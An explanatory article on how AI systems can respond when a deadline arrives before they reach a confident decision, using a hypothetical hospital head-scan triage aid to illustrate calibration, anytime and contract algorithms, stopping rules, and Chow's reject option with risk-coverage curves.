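# How AI systems should behave when they cannot decide in time

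## What can an AI system do when time runs out?

An AI system can usually produce something useful before its deadline, the moment after which an answer loses some or all of its value. Sometimes the deadline comes before the system has reached a well-supported decision, and what happens then depends on choices its designers made, or neglected to make, long before. This problem arises for a chatbot with a cap on the length of its reasoning, a driverless car that meets something unfamiliar on the road, and software that helps a hospital decide which patient a doctor should see first.

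Suppose a hospital uses an AI aid to sort head scans. A patient who has fallen down the stairs gets a CT scan, and the aid has 60 seconds to rate its urgency as immediate, urgent, soon or routine. A radiologist reads the scans in order of urgency and will set the urgency level herself if the aid sends her a request. She is the overseer, the person responsible for the system's decisions. After 60 seconds, the hospital's worklist software files the scan in the queue, whether or not it has a level.

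The aid is hypothetical, but broadly similar products are common. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) count more than 87 devices that their employer, the US Food and Drug Administration, has cleared for moving suspicious images up a radiologist's list. Most detect a single disease and have no four-level scale. They may also need far more than a minute. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, the software took at least 4.6 minutes per emergency brain scan and averaged 11.9, while the radiologists averaged 70.9.

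### Three ways of failing to decide

At the sixtieth second, the aid may have no level to give because its computation is unfinished. For example, it may have checked only 20 of the 32 slices, and any bleed could be in the other 12. More time would let it finish. The delay may also have causes other than the difficulty of the case. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes software that screens abdominal scans. The software took an average of 2.8 minutes per scan across 991 scans, and about half of that time was spent moving images between computers. Nearly 95% of the results came back within five minutes, but the slowest took 46.5 minutes.

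The aid may also finish its computation and still have a doubtful answer. After 15 seconds it has gone through every slice and puts the probability of "immediate" at 45%, "urgent" at 40%, "soon" at 10% and "routine" at 5%. The remaining 45 seconds may be of little use, because a bright patch can be fresh blood or a harmless calcium deposit, and the scan may not contain enough information to tell which. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025) tested a haemorrhage detector on head-injury patients in Poitiers, France, and traced 16 of its 46 false alarms to calcification.

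The aid may also be waiting for a person. It sent the case to the radiologist at second 20, but she is on the phone with a surgeon and has not replied. A faster computer or a sharper image would not help.

These situations look alike from the outside because the field for the urgency level is empty in each. Mabit and colleagues began with 819 scans of head injuries and had to drop 67 because the hospital's image archive held no AI report for them. They do not separate scans that the software never received from scans on which it failed. The detector's accuracy figures also exclude these 67 scans, and leaving out cases without an answer is a general hazard in judging such systems.

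### Confidence and calibration

The 45% that the aid attached to "immediate" is its confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer being right. Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. Suppose that over a month the aid assigns levels to 200 scans, each with 80% confidence. The aid is well calibrated at 80% if radiologists later find that 160 of those levels were correct. If they find only 130 correct, or 65%, the aid is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and a radiologist who trusted the stated figure would have expected 40 mistakes when there were 70.

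The detector in Poitiers came out at almost exactly that rate. It flagged 133 scans as showing a haemorrhage and was right about 87 of them, or 65.4%. This is a success rate and not a confidence that the software stated, but it is the confidence that a flag deserved in that hospital. Elsewhere a flag may deserve less. Write π for the share of patients who have a haemorrhage, Se for the detector's sensitivity (the share of haemorrhages it flags) and Sp for its specificity (the share of scans without haemorrhage that it leaves alone). The probability that a flag is right is then

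π·Se / (π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)).

In Poitiers, the prevalence π was 0.144, the sensitivity Se was 0.888 and the specificity Sp was 0.921, which gives a 65% probability that a flag is right. Among the 4,946 emergency head scans in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, only about 5.4% showed a haemorrhage. If the Poitiers detector were used on those scans with the same sensitivity and specificity, that probability would fall to 39%. So a confidence score that is calibrated in one hospital can be badly wrong in another. Similarly, a score calibrated on completed runs may not be accurate for a run cut short by a deadline.

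A well-calibrated aid can still lack skill. One that gave every patient in Poitiers a 14.4% chance of a bleed would have been perfectly calibrated on those patients but useless for telling which of them were more likely to bleed.

### Deadlines and budgets

Real-time computing, the branch of computer science that deals with machines such as flight controls and pacemakers, has standard terms for lateness. Buttazzo (2011), in *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems*, classifies tasks by the effect of a late result. A task is hard if a late result may be catastrophic for whatever the system controls. It is firm if a late result is useless but does no damage, as with a video frame that arrives after its turn. It is soft if a late result is still useful, though less so than one on time, as with a slow response to a keystroke. *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2025)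 adds that once a hard deadline has passed, the damage grows with time.

According to Buttazzo, engineers should guarantee before the system runs that hard tasks will meet their deadlines. They should have the system check firm tasks as it runs and abort those that cannot finish in time. For soft tasks, they should aim for a short average response time. A good average is not enough when a deadline is hard, because individual tasks can still finish far too late. Buttazzo illustrates this with a story about a man who drowned in a stream with an average depth of six inches. The abdominal scan is another example, since it took 46.5 minutes in a system with an average of 2.8.

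The deadline for the head scan is soft if the worklist accepts a level that arrives at second 75 and moves the scan up accordingly, but firm, at least in the software, if the worklist ignores late levels. A patient with a growing bleed also faces a hard deadline, although nobody knows at which minute it falls. The type of deadline therefore depends on the surroundings as much as on the task, and a hospital can turn a firm deadline into a soft one by changing a setting.

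A deadline also limits a system's budget, the time or computation it may use on a case. For language models, engineers usually measure this in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word that the model produces one at a time. An aid that is given a 60-second limit at the start can plan to use 40 seconds on the slices, 15 on a second look at anything suspicious, and the last five on writing down the level.

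A plan that is sensible for a known deadline can fail when an interruption comes without warning. Suppose a telephone call from the ward alarms the radiologist, and she opens the scan at second 23. The 60-second plan gives her nothing, even if the aid had found a large bleed by second 10, because the plan left the writing to the end. Systems that face such interruptions need an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment, returns its best result so far and tends to produce better results with more time.

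### The possible responses

Suppose the aid reaches its deadline without a decision it can stand behind. The hospital might then receive any of the following.

| Response | What it looks like for the head scan |
|---|---|
| Answer anyway | "Immediate", in the same form as every other result |
| Partial answer | "No bleed in the lower 20 slices; upper 12 still unread" |
| Flagged answer | "Immediate, but confidence is only 45%" |
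| Abstention | "No level: image quality too poor" |
| Deferral | A request on the radiologist's screen to set the level herself |
| Fallback action | The worklist files the scan as "urgent", the hospital's preset level for any scan without a result |

When an aid answers anyway, the radiologist gets a level but can't distinguish it from one assigned with 99% confidence. Partial and flagged answers are easy to confuse because both carry a warning. A partial answer covers some of the task and identifies the missing part, while a flagged answer covers the whole task and warns that confidence is low or that checking was cut short.

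The order in which an aid works determines which of these answers it can give. *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* describes tasks with a mandatory part, which must finish for the result to be acceptable, and an optional part that refines it. For example, a video server on a congested network can send the base layer of a frame and omit the enhancements. If the aid makes a coarse pass over all 32 slices before inspecting them closely, it can still give a flagged answer when interrupted halfway through the inspection. If it inspects each slice closely in turn without that first pass, it can give only a partial answer when interrupted.

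Abstention means declining to answer and saying so. Existing products refuse cases quite often, mostly before computing anything. The detector in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* excluded 46 scans at its first step because of inadequate image quality. The abdominal system rejected 1,706 of the 2,697 scans sent to it (63%), mainly because they did not meet its slice thickness rules. Such a refusal counts as abstention only if someone is told about it. A system can also refuse after the computation if its confidence is too low, and researchers call this the reject option.

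A system that abstains leaves the case with nobody in particular, whereas deferral passes the decision to a named person or another system. Deferral therefore needs a recipient who has time to act. A request that reaches the radiologist at second 59 is hardly better than none. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) points out that no machine can promise to meet every deadline, since hardware breaks, but a medical device that is about to miss one can at least alert the hospital staff. The alert is useful because it comes before the deadline.

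A fallback action requires nothing from the aid, so the worklist's own timer can carry it out even when the aid has crashed. This also means the action takes no account of what is in the scan. A fallback combines easily with the other responses. For example, the aid might defer to the radiologist at second 20, with the worklist set to file the scan as "urgent" if she has not replied by second 60. Not every response is available in every situation. An aid that is already waiting for the radiologist gains little by deferring to her again, and one that has read only a few slices may have no level to flag.

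### Silence is a choice too

Suppose the aid returns nothing and nobody at the hospital has planned for that. The patient's scan stays on the list at the hospital's default priority, which somebody chose, even if only by accepting the software as it came. The emergency department in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* read its scans in order of arrival before it introduced AI alerts. Other hospitals prioritize scans by type of referral, which in *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* was "acute", "subacute" or "routine".

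Falling back on a default can delay a diagnosis by hours. According to the review *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU*, Arbabshirani and colleagues ran a haemorrhage detector on a hospital's scans for three months. It moved 60 scans from "routine" to "stat" (immediate), and the median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19. If the detector had returned nothing for those 60 scans, they would have stayed routine. Nobody recorded whether the patients fared better as a result of the change in priority.

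Under the definition in eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, radiological triage software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". A scan without an AI result is therefore handled as it would have been without the software, so one might conclude that failing to produce a result does no harm.

A simple calculation of waiting times counts against this. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) starts from a simple model in which scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them in order. If T is the average reading time and ρ is the fraction of her time that she spends reading, the average wait is T·ρ/(1 − ρ). Mastrianni and colleagues use a T of 30 minutes and a ρ of 0.8 for a moderately busy clinic, which gives an average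 wait of 120 minutes.

Suppose software flags a quarter of the scans, and the radiologist interrupts other work to read those first. A flagged scan then waits only behind other flagged scans, so ρ is 0.2 and the average wait is 30 × 0.2/0.8, or 7.5 minutes. But the radiologist has as much work as before. If flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read on average, the mean wait over the whole queue stays at 120 minutes, and the average wait for the unflagged scans is (120 − 0.25 × 7.5)/0.75, or 157.5 minutes.

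If the aid returns no result for a scan, the scan waits with the unflagged ones. Mastrianni and colleagues make an equivalent assumption about diseases that no device covers, treating every such scan as if a device had labelled it negative. In this example, a scan with no result waits 37.5 minutes longer than it would without the software, and two and a half hours longer than if the software had flagged it. The regulation keeps the scan on the list but does not prevent the longer wait.

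The size of the effect depends on how many other scans jump ahead. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a clinic with one device, which flagged blocked arteries in the brain, and tracked patients with a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and its outer covering. The patients with bleeds waited a little under 15 minutes longer on average at the setting that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries. As false alarms increased, the extra wait grew to about 50 minutes. These figures come from the simulation, because the researchers have no clinical data yet on a queue with several diseases and devices.

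If the hospital files unlabelled scans as "routine", a scan the aid has not labelled after 60 seconds goes to the same place in the list as one it confidently labelled "routine", and the radiologist cannot tell from the list which is which. If the hospital files unlabelled scans as "urgent", those patients move up and others wait longer.

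## How can a system always have an answer ready?

If the aid hasn't assigned a head scan a level within sixty seconds, the scan goes to the worklist's default position. The aid can avoid this by working out a rough level early and using the rest of the minute to improve it. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the name "anytime algorithms" for such procedures.

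Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. A program that took a fixed four seconds per object would waste time when the belt was nearly empty and miss objects when several came at once.

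Dean and Boddy also want the robot to be able to suspend such an algorithm and resume it with almost no overhead, which matters when the robot must divide one processor's time between two objects. Many older methods work this way, including numerical procedures that approach a solution by repeated correction and the look-ahead searches in game programs.

### Performance profiles

To plan with such an algorithm, a designer must know how fast its answers improve. A performance profile gives the expected quality of the answer as a function of running time. Quality can be the probability that a level is right, or the length of a delivery route compared with the shortest possible one. Designers usually get a profile by running the algorithm on many past cases, recording the quality at regular intervals and averaging the results across cases.

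Dean and Boddy distinguish several ways an answer's value can change with computing time. Under diminishing returns, each further second adds no more value than the one before it. Under what they call one-shot improvement, the answer has no value until some time τ, when it jumps to its full value and stays there. Most conventional programs follow the one-shot pattern because they print a result only at the end.

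The profile's shape also determines how to share time among several cases. Suppose two head scans have identical profiles with diminishing returns, and one is due at second 40 and the other at second 60. Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the last deadline. Only the later scan can use the final 20 seconds, so it gets them. Each slice of the first 40 seconds then goes to whichever scan would improve more. Because the later scan already has 20 seconds, the earlier one gets 30 of the 40 and the later one gets 10, for a total of 30 each. This rule fails with one-shot profiles, because a scan that gets slightly less than τ doesn't improve at all.

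Larger systems chain several anytime algorithms together, and *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problems of controlling them. If one component of the aid sharpens the image and another searches it for bleeds, extra seconds of sharpening give the search a better image but less time.

### Interruptible and contract algorithms

Some procedures give better answers with more time but need their time budget set at the start. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein called these contract algorithms and distinguished them from interruptible algorithms, which need no budget and can return their current answer at any moment. A contract algorithm with a budget of 60 seconds chooses its settings to finish within that time, and it may have no answer if someone stops it after 50 seconds.

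*Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives examples of both interruptible and contract algorithms. Hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small changes to a solution and keeps those that help, is interruptible. Dynamic programming, which fills in a table of small results and combines them into larger ones, often yields contract algorithms. The important entries may come last, so a half-full table may be useless. The paper's example of an unpredictable deadline is a share-trading program that runs long simulations to price its holdings. When the bid for a share changes, the program must immediately buy, sell or hold, using whatever results the simulations have produced so far.

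An interruptible algorithm is more convenient than a contract algorithm. But *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) points out that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain. It is also easier to prove guarantees about them. Russell and Zilberstein therefore looked for a general way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one.

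### The factor of four

One method is to run a contract algorithm repeatedly with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, always keeping the result of the longest run that has finished. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends, because the system has used nearly all of that run's time but has no result from it yet.

| Length of run | Run ends at | Longest finished run just before that | Time elapsed ÷ that run |
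|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | none | – |
| 2 s | 3 s | 1 s | 3 |
| 4 s | 7 s | 2 s | 3.5 |
| 8 s | 15 s | 4 s | 3.75 |
| 16 s | 31 s | 8 s | 3.875 |
| 32 s | 63 s | 16 s | 3.94 |

The first four runs take 15 seconds in all, so an interruption just before second 15 leaves only the 4-second result. In general, the run of length 2ⁿ ends at second 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and the longest run finished before then has length 2ⁿ⁻¹. The ratio between them is

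(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹,

which comes ever closer to four without reaching it. Researchers call the worst case over all interruption times the acceleration ratio. A processor four times as fast would make up for not having known the deadline.

Suppose the triage aid uses this schedule. If the radiologist opens the scan at second 23, the aid can give her the result of an 8-second run. If she opens it at second 60, she gets the result of a 16-second run, because the 32-second run needs three more seconds to finish. The loss in quality can be much smaller than the loss in time. If quality follows the curve 1 − e^(−t/10), where 1 is a perfect answer, a 60-second run reaches 0.998 and a 16-second run reaches 0.80.

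No other constant growth rate has a better worst case than doubling. If each run is b times as long as the last, the same calculation gives a worst case of b²/(b − 1). This is smallest at b = 2, where it is 4, and rises to 4.5 at both b = 1.5 and b = 3.

No other pattern of runs helps either, as Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, established. The proof by Bernstein and colleagues covers any number of processors and becomes short for one. Let T(k) be the total time of the first k runs, each longer than the last. Just before run k + 1 ends, the longest finished run has length T(k) − T(k − 1). If the schedule has an acceleration ratio r, then

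T(k + 1) ≤ r · (T(k) − T(k − 1)).

Let p(k) be the growth T(k + 1)/T(k). Dividing both sides by T(k) gives p(k) ≤ r · (1 − 1/p(k − 1)). If the growth ever fails to shrink from one step to the next, then r is at least p²/(p − 1), where p is the growth before that step. If the growth shrinks at every step, it approaches a limit, and the same bound holds with p as the limit. In both cases r is at least 4, because p² − 4p + 4 equals (p − 2)², which cannot be negative, so p²/(p − 1) is never below 4. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules reach 4, under very mild assumptions.

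Adding processors lowers the factor. Bernstein and colleagues show that the best possible factor with m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors, 1.9 for four and 1.4 for ten.

A forecast of the deadline also helps, but relying on it to be exact is risky. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier result by Angelopoulos and Kamali, in which a system shifts the doubling schedule so that a run ends exactly at the forecast deadline. The ratio falls from 4 to 2 if the forecast is right, and is still no worse than 4 if it is wrong. For a forecast of 60 seconds, the last runs would take 7.5, 15 and 30 seconds, with the final run ending at the deadline. But if the interruption comes at second 59, the system has only the 15-second result, and the ratio is 3.93. Angelopoulos and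 colleagues prove that every schedule with these two guarantees has this weakness. Aiming for a slightly earlier time avoids most of this risk but gives up a little of the benefit. If the schedule aims for second 55, the last run takes 27.5 seconds, and an interruption anywhere between seconds 55 and 60 gives a ratio of at most 2.2.

Often a system has only a rough idea of when it will be interrupted. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume a known probability distribution of deadlines and divide the average deadline by the average length of the longest finished run. They find a schedule that lowers this ratio to 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, while keeping the worst case at 4. They also show that for some distributions, no schedule with that worst case achieves a lower average ratio.

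### Is more thinking worth the cost?

An algorithm that can stop at any moment leaves open when it should stop, if nobody interrupts it. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a workshop paper from 1987, Eric Horvitz treated this as a decision like any other, with benefits and costs. He separated the value of the result itself from the cost of the delay in getting it. In the notation that later authors took over from a 1991 book by Russell and Eric Wefald, the value of an answer of quality q at time t is

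U(q, t) = V(q) − C(t),

where V is the intrinsic value of the answer and C the cost of time. The net value of computing for a further Δ seconds is then

E[V(q at t + Δ)] − V(q at t) − [C(t + Δ) − C(t)],

where E stands for the expected value, since nobody can be sure how much the extra time will improve the answer. The system should continue while some further stretch of computing has a positive net value.

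Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work through a numerical case. The value of the answer rises as 1 − e^(−kt) with k = 0.1, and each second of delay costs c = 0.04. At first a second of computing adds almost 0.1 to the value, far more than it costs. The gain per second shrinks, and it equals the cost at

t* = ln(k/c)/k = 10 · ln 2.5 = 9.16 seconds.

By then the answer is worth 0.60, but the delay has taken away about 0.37, which leaves 0.23. If the situation becomes more urgent and c doubles to 0.08, the best stopping time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value falls to 0.02. At c = 0.1, even the first moment of computing loses as much value through delay as it adds, so the system should not start.

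A stored answer can therefore be the better choice in an emergency. In the urgent version of this case, a stored answer worth only 0.05 would beat the best answer the system could compute. Horvitz makes the same point about an automated system in an intensive-care unit that must decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient with breathing trouble. The system can estimate the probability of the disease with a slow simulation that becomes very precise, or with a rough method that improves faster at the start. The simulation is worth more while the patient is fairly stable. When the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, delay does more harm and the rough method becomes preferable. Horvitz argues that under even more severe pressure, a general default rule may have more expected value than anything the system could compute.

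A real system has to estimate its future progress. The simplest approach is to fix a running time in advance from the performance profile. Eric Hansen and Zilberstein developed methods in 2001 that instead check the algorithm's progress as it runs and revise the decision about when to stop. These checks can stop the algorithm too early if they look only one step ahead. Suppose the aid gains nothing between seconds 20 and 30, while it loads the upper slices, and then improves sharply. A one-step rule stops at second 20 because one more second would bring no improvement, although another 15 seconds would have improved the answer more than enough to justify the delay.

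In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) compared stopping rules on the standard problem of finding a short round trip through 50 to 90 cities. Rules that looked only one step ahead lost between 14% and 57% of utility on average, while those that looked further ahead lost between 1% and 4%. Within each group, rules that relied on a profile compiled in advance did worse than those that predicted further progress by fitting a curve to progress so far on the current problem.

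Svegliato and colleagues also list reasons to distrust compiled profiles. Building one often means solving more than a thousand cases to completion, which can take days or weeks. Any change to the algorithm or the problem means starting again. The practice cases may not resemble the real ones. For the triage aid, a new scanner or a different mix of patients could make last year's profile misleading.

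### Imprecise computation

Engineers of real-time systems arrived at a similar idea by starting with deadlines that a machine must not miss and asking what work it could leave out. Jane Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed this approach in the 1980s and called it imprecise computation. It divides a task into mandatory and optional parts, the same split that lets a video server drop the enhancements to a frame.

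The scheduler first reserves time for every mandatory part, then divides the remaining time among the optional ones. Suppose the aid's coarse pass over a scan takes 12 seconds and its close inspection takes 40, and three scans arrive together, all due in 60 seconds. If the aid treats each scan as one indivisible 52-second job, it finishes one and has no result for the other two. If the coarse pass is mandatory and the inspection optional, all three scans have a rough level by second 36, and 24 seconds remain for a closer look at the most suspicious one.

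Some optional parts refine the result step by step, so every additional second helps. Others are steps that a machine can skip, as when a radar keeps its previous estimate of the background noise. A designer can also write a slow and a fast version of a program and let the scheduler choose between them. A skippable step or a slow version brings no benefit until it is complete, so the scheduler should begin it only if there is time to finish.

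This arrangement guarantees only the mandatory parts, but the guarantee is firmer than a pure anytime algorithm's. If engineers know the longest time each mandatory part can take and how many cases can arrive at once, they can check beforehand that these parts will finish on time. In the example, the coarse passes for five scans would take the whole minute, so a sixth scan would miss its deadline. A hospital that expects six has to buy another processor or shorten the coarse pass.

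### When the answer so far is no good

The best answer so far may still be bad. Two seconds into analyzing a scan, an aid's best answer could be "routine" only because most scans are routine. If it gives that answer without a warning, the radiologist might have been better off with an empty field.

The usual remedy is to set a minimum quality for answers. The aid might withhold its level until its coarse pass has covered all 32 slices, and abstain if it is interrupted earlier. It would then lack an answer at some moments, but strictly speaking every system does. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that without further assumptions, no schedule can keep its ratio within any fixed limit if the interruption may come arbitrarily early. One solution is to assume that the interruption comes after the first run has finished. Designers then have to provide something else for earlier interruptions, such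 as the default reaction that Dean and Boddy's robot carries out when it has too little time to compute one.

A minimum quality level also depends on how well the system can measure the quality of its answer. A route planner can add up the length of its current route and compare it with earlier ones. An aid that reads scans cannot check its answer against the correct one, so it has to rely on its confidence. The hospital would therefore have to test whether that confidence matches the aid's accuracy, both on runs stopped at various times and on complete runs.

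Quality may also jump late, and an average profile can hide this. If each scan yields its answer all at once, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in the minute, the average quality over a thousand scans rises in a straight line and reaches one half at second 30. At that point, about 500 scans have a complete answer and the rest have none. A designer who looked only at the average would expect steady progress on every scan. A language model cut off mid-reasoning might likewise have written down no answer.

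The doubling construction gives limited protection here. Suppose a patient's scan must be read within 60 seconds, and a run shorter than 20 seconds yields nothing. At the deadline the aid has only the result of a 16-second run, which is worthless, and the first useful result arrives at second 63. The factor of four still holds, since it guarantees a 20-second run only by second 80.

How much a late jump in quality matters depends on how predictable the deadline is. Dean and Boddy accept that a one-shot program performs well if the time available hardly varies and engineers have tuned the program to it, but they consider such cases somewhat rare. For variable deadlines, Horvitz proposes limiting the size of the jumps, so that a small cut in computing time can reduce the value of the result only by a bounded amount. Such a limit can be hard to meet. Mouaddib and Zilberstein report in *Knowledge-Based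 Anytime Computation* that earlier attempts with knowledge-based systems, which reason from stored expertise, did not produce consistent and predictable improvement. Their design arranges the reasoning in a hierarchy of units so that quality rises in smaller steps.

More time can even make an answer worse. Dean and Boddy mention that the world may change while the robot works on old sensor readings, making its conclusions obsolete. Keeping the best result so far does not solve this, because the best result at second 5 may describe a situation that no longer exists at second 50. The system has to consider the age of its information when deciding whether to keep working, or take new readings and have less time to analyse them.

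### Steps that must not stop halfway

Some half-finished work is worse than none. If a bank's computer stops a transfer after the withdrawal, the money has left one account without reaching the other. An anytime algorithm that wrote its intermediate states straight into the database would do damage, because half of an update doesn't approximate the whole update.

Database engineers deal with this by making the step all-or-nothing. The software groups the withdrawal and the deposit into one transaction and restores the earlier state if anything interrupts it. The triage aid can likewise prepare a new level in a private copy and replace the old level in a single operation, so that the worklist always contains one complete result. The doubling construction already does this with whole runs, discarding an unfinished run and keeping the last finished one.

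A system must reserve time at the end for an all-or-nothing step. If replacing the level takes five seconds, an aid with a 60-second deadline must not begin the replacement at second 57, even if it has just found a better level. Reserving this time protects the answer already in the queue, but the system loses some late improvements.

Setting the reserve is harder when the step is a physical action, because actions take different amounts of time and software cannot restore the earlier state. Dean and Boddy's robot may only need to press a button that sends an object into a bin, which takes almost no time, or it may need to grasp the object. Its deadline for thinking is the moment the object reaches the end of the belt minus the time the chosen action takes. Suppose the object gets there at second 10 and grasping takes three seconds. The robot can keep analysing until second 10 if it is going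 to press the button, but only until second 7 if it is going to grasp. If its best guess changes from pressing to grasping at second 8, it no longer has time to grasp the object.

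## When is no answer better than a doubtful one?

An aid that always has a level ready will sometimes have one that is probably wrong. The hospital then has to weigh the harm of a wrong level against the trouble of having none. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out how to make the same tradeoff for machines that read printed characters, and so when they should give no answer.

### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. If the most probable level for a scan has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, because the aid is wrong that often. Abstaining costs c. Answering is therefore at least as good when

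1 − p ≤ c, or p ≥ 1 − c.

If the hospital judges that five abstentions do as much harm as one wrong level, c is 0.2 and the aid should answer only when its confidence is at least 80%. For the earlier scan, its confidence in "immediate" was only 45%, so answering would do an average harm of 0.55, compared with 0.2 for abstaining.

A system should also never abstain if the penalty for abstaining, c, is too high. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) point out in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* that with two possible answers the limit is 1/2, because the system's better guess is right at least half the time. With four levels, the best guess has at least a 25% chance of being right, so abstaining can help only if c is below 0.75.

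The rule depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes, at c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But miscalibration near the threshold does matter. If the aid is right only 65% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%, the average loss from those answers is 0.35, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A hospital might require 90% confidence for "routine" if the aid tends to be overconfident about that level.

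Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the harm from giving a patient too high a level is only 0.2, because the radiologist soon notices. The average harm from answering "immediate" is then 0.55 × 0.2, or 0.11, so the aid should give that answer even though its confidence is only 45%.

### The risk–coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a system that may abstain as a pair of functions. The predictor f gives an answer for case x, and the selection function g determines whether the system returns it (g = 1) or abstains (g = 0). Together they form a selective classifier. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

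coverage = E[g(x)], selective risk = E[ℓ(x)·g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where ℓ is 1 if f is wrong about x and 0 if it is right. Moving the threshold changes both quantities, and plotting one against the other gives the risk–coverage curve.

A curve for ten scans takes a few minutes to work out by hand. The table lists the scans in order of the aid's confidence, highest first. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the aid answers that scan and all above it.

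| Scan | Confidence | Level correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 92% | yes | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 88% | no | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 84% | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 76% | yes | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 65% | no | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 55% | yes | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 45% | no | 100% | 30% |

With a threshold of 80%, the aid answers six scans and gets one wrong. Its stated confidences imply 0.45 expected errors among those six, so with four abstentions at 0.2 each, the expected penalty is 1.25. No other threshold has a lower expected penalty, and for answering all ten scans it is 2.04. The actual penalty was 1.8. In hindsight, the aid would have done best to answer only the first four scans, for a penalty of 1.2, but ten cases are far too few for choosing a threshold by its results.

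Over many cases, the more a calibrated system abstains, the fewer errors each further abstention prevents. Chow showed this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates the result that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, expressed as a probability of error. If an aid that reads scans already abstains below 80% confidence and raises that threshold slightly, the next hundred scans it abstains on would have contained about 20 errors. At a threshold of 99%, the next hundred would have contained about one.

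A system that guarantees zero errors may have to reject every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener study an idealised setting in which some rule in a known set classifies everything correctly. A system can keep every rule that fits its training data and answer only when all of them agree, so it never errs. If the set of rules is finite, the share of cases it rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m as the number of training examples m grows. But for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, they construct a distribution of cases on which any system that guarantees zero errors must reject everything.

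Chow's rule also requires designers to put a number on how bad it is to give no answer, which they may be unable to do. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with an autopilot that disengages. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two alternatives: designers can fix the highest acceptable error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise errors. In the radiologist's case, a limit of 15% errors gives a coverage of 70%. If she has time to set only two of the ten levels herself, coverage has to be 80% and a quarter of the aid's answers are wrong.

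When a system can abstain, its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the share of cases it answered. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compares tools that infer voters' race or ethnicity from their names. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 50.5% of nearly 18,000 voters and was right about 89.3% of those. The statistical tool pyethnicity was right about 90.0% of the same voters. On the half of voters it was most confident about, pyethnicity was right 94.1% of the time. Much of the language model's high accuracy therefore came from abstaining, and pyethnicity's confidence was a better guide to which voters to leave out.

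### Adding a rejector to a finished model

The simplest way to build a selective classifier is to put a threshold on a trained model's confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two confidence scores on image classifiers. Softmax response is the largest of the probability-like values that the network's last layer assigns to the possible labels. Monte Carlo dropout runs an image through the network several times, disabling random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the classifier answered 60% of the images, its error rate on those images was 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with dropout, although the underlying predictor was the same.

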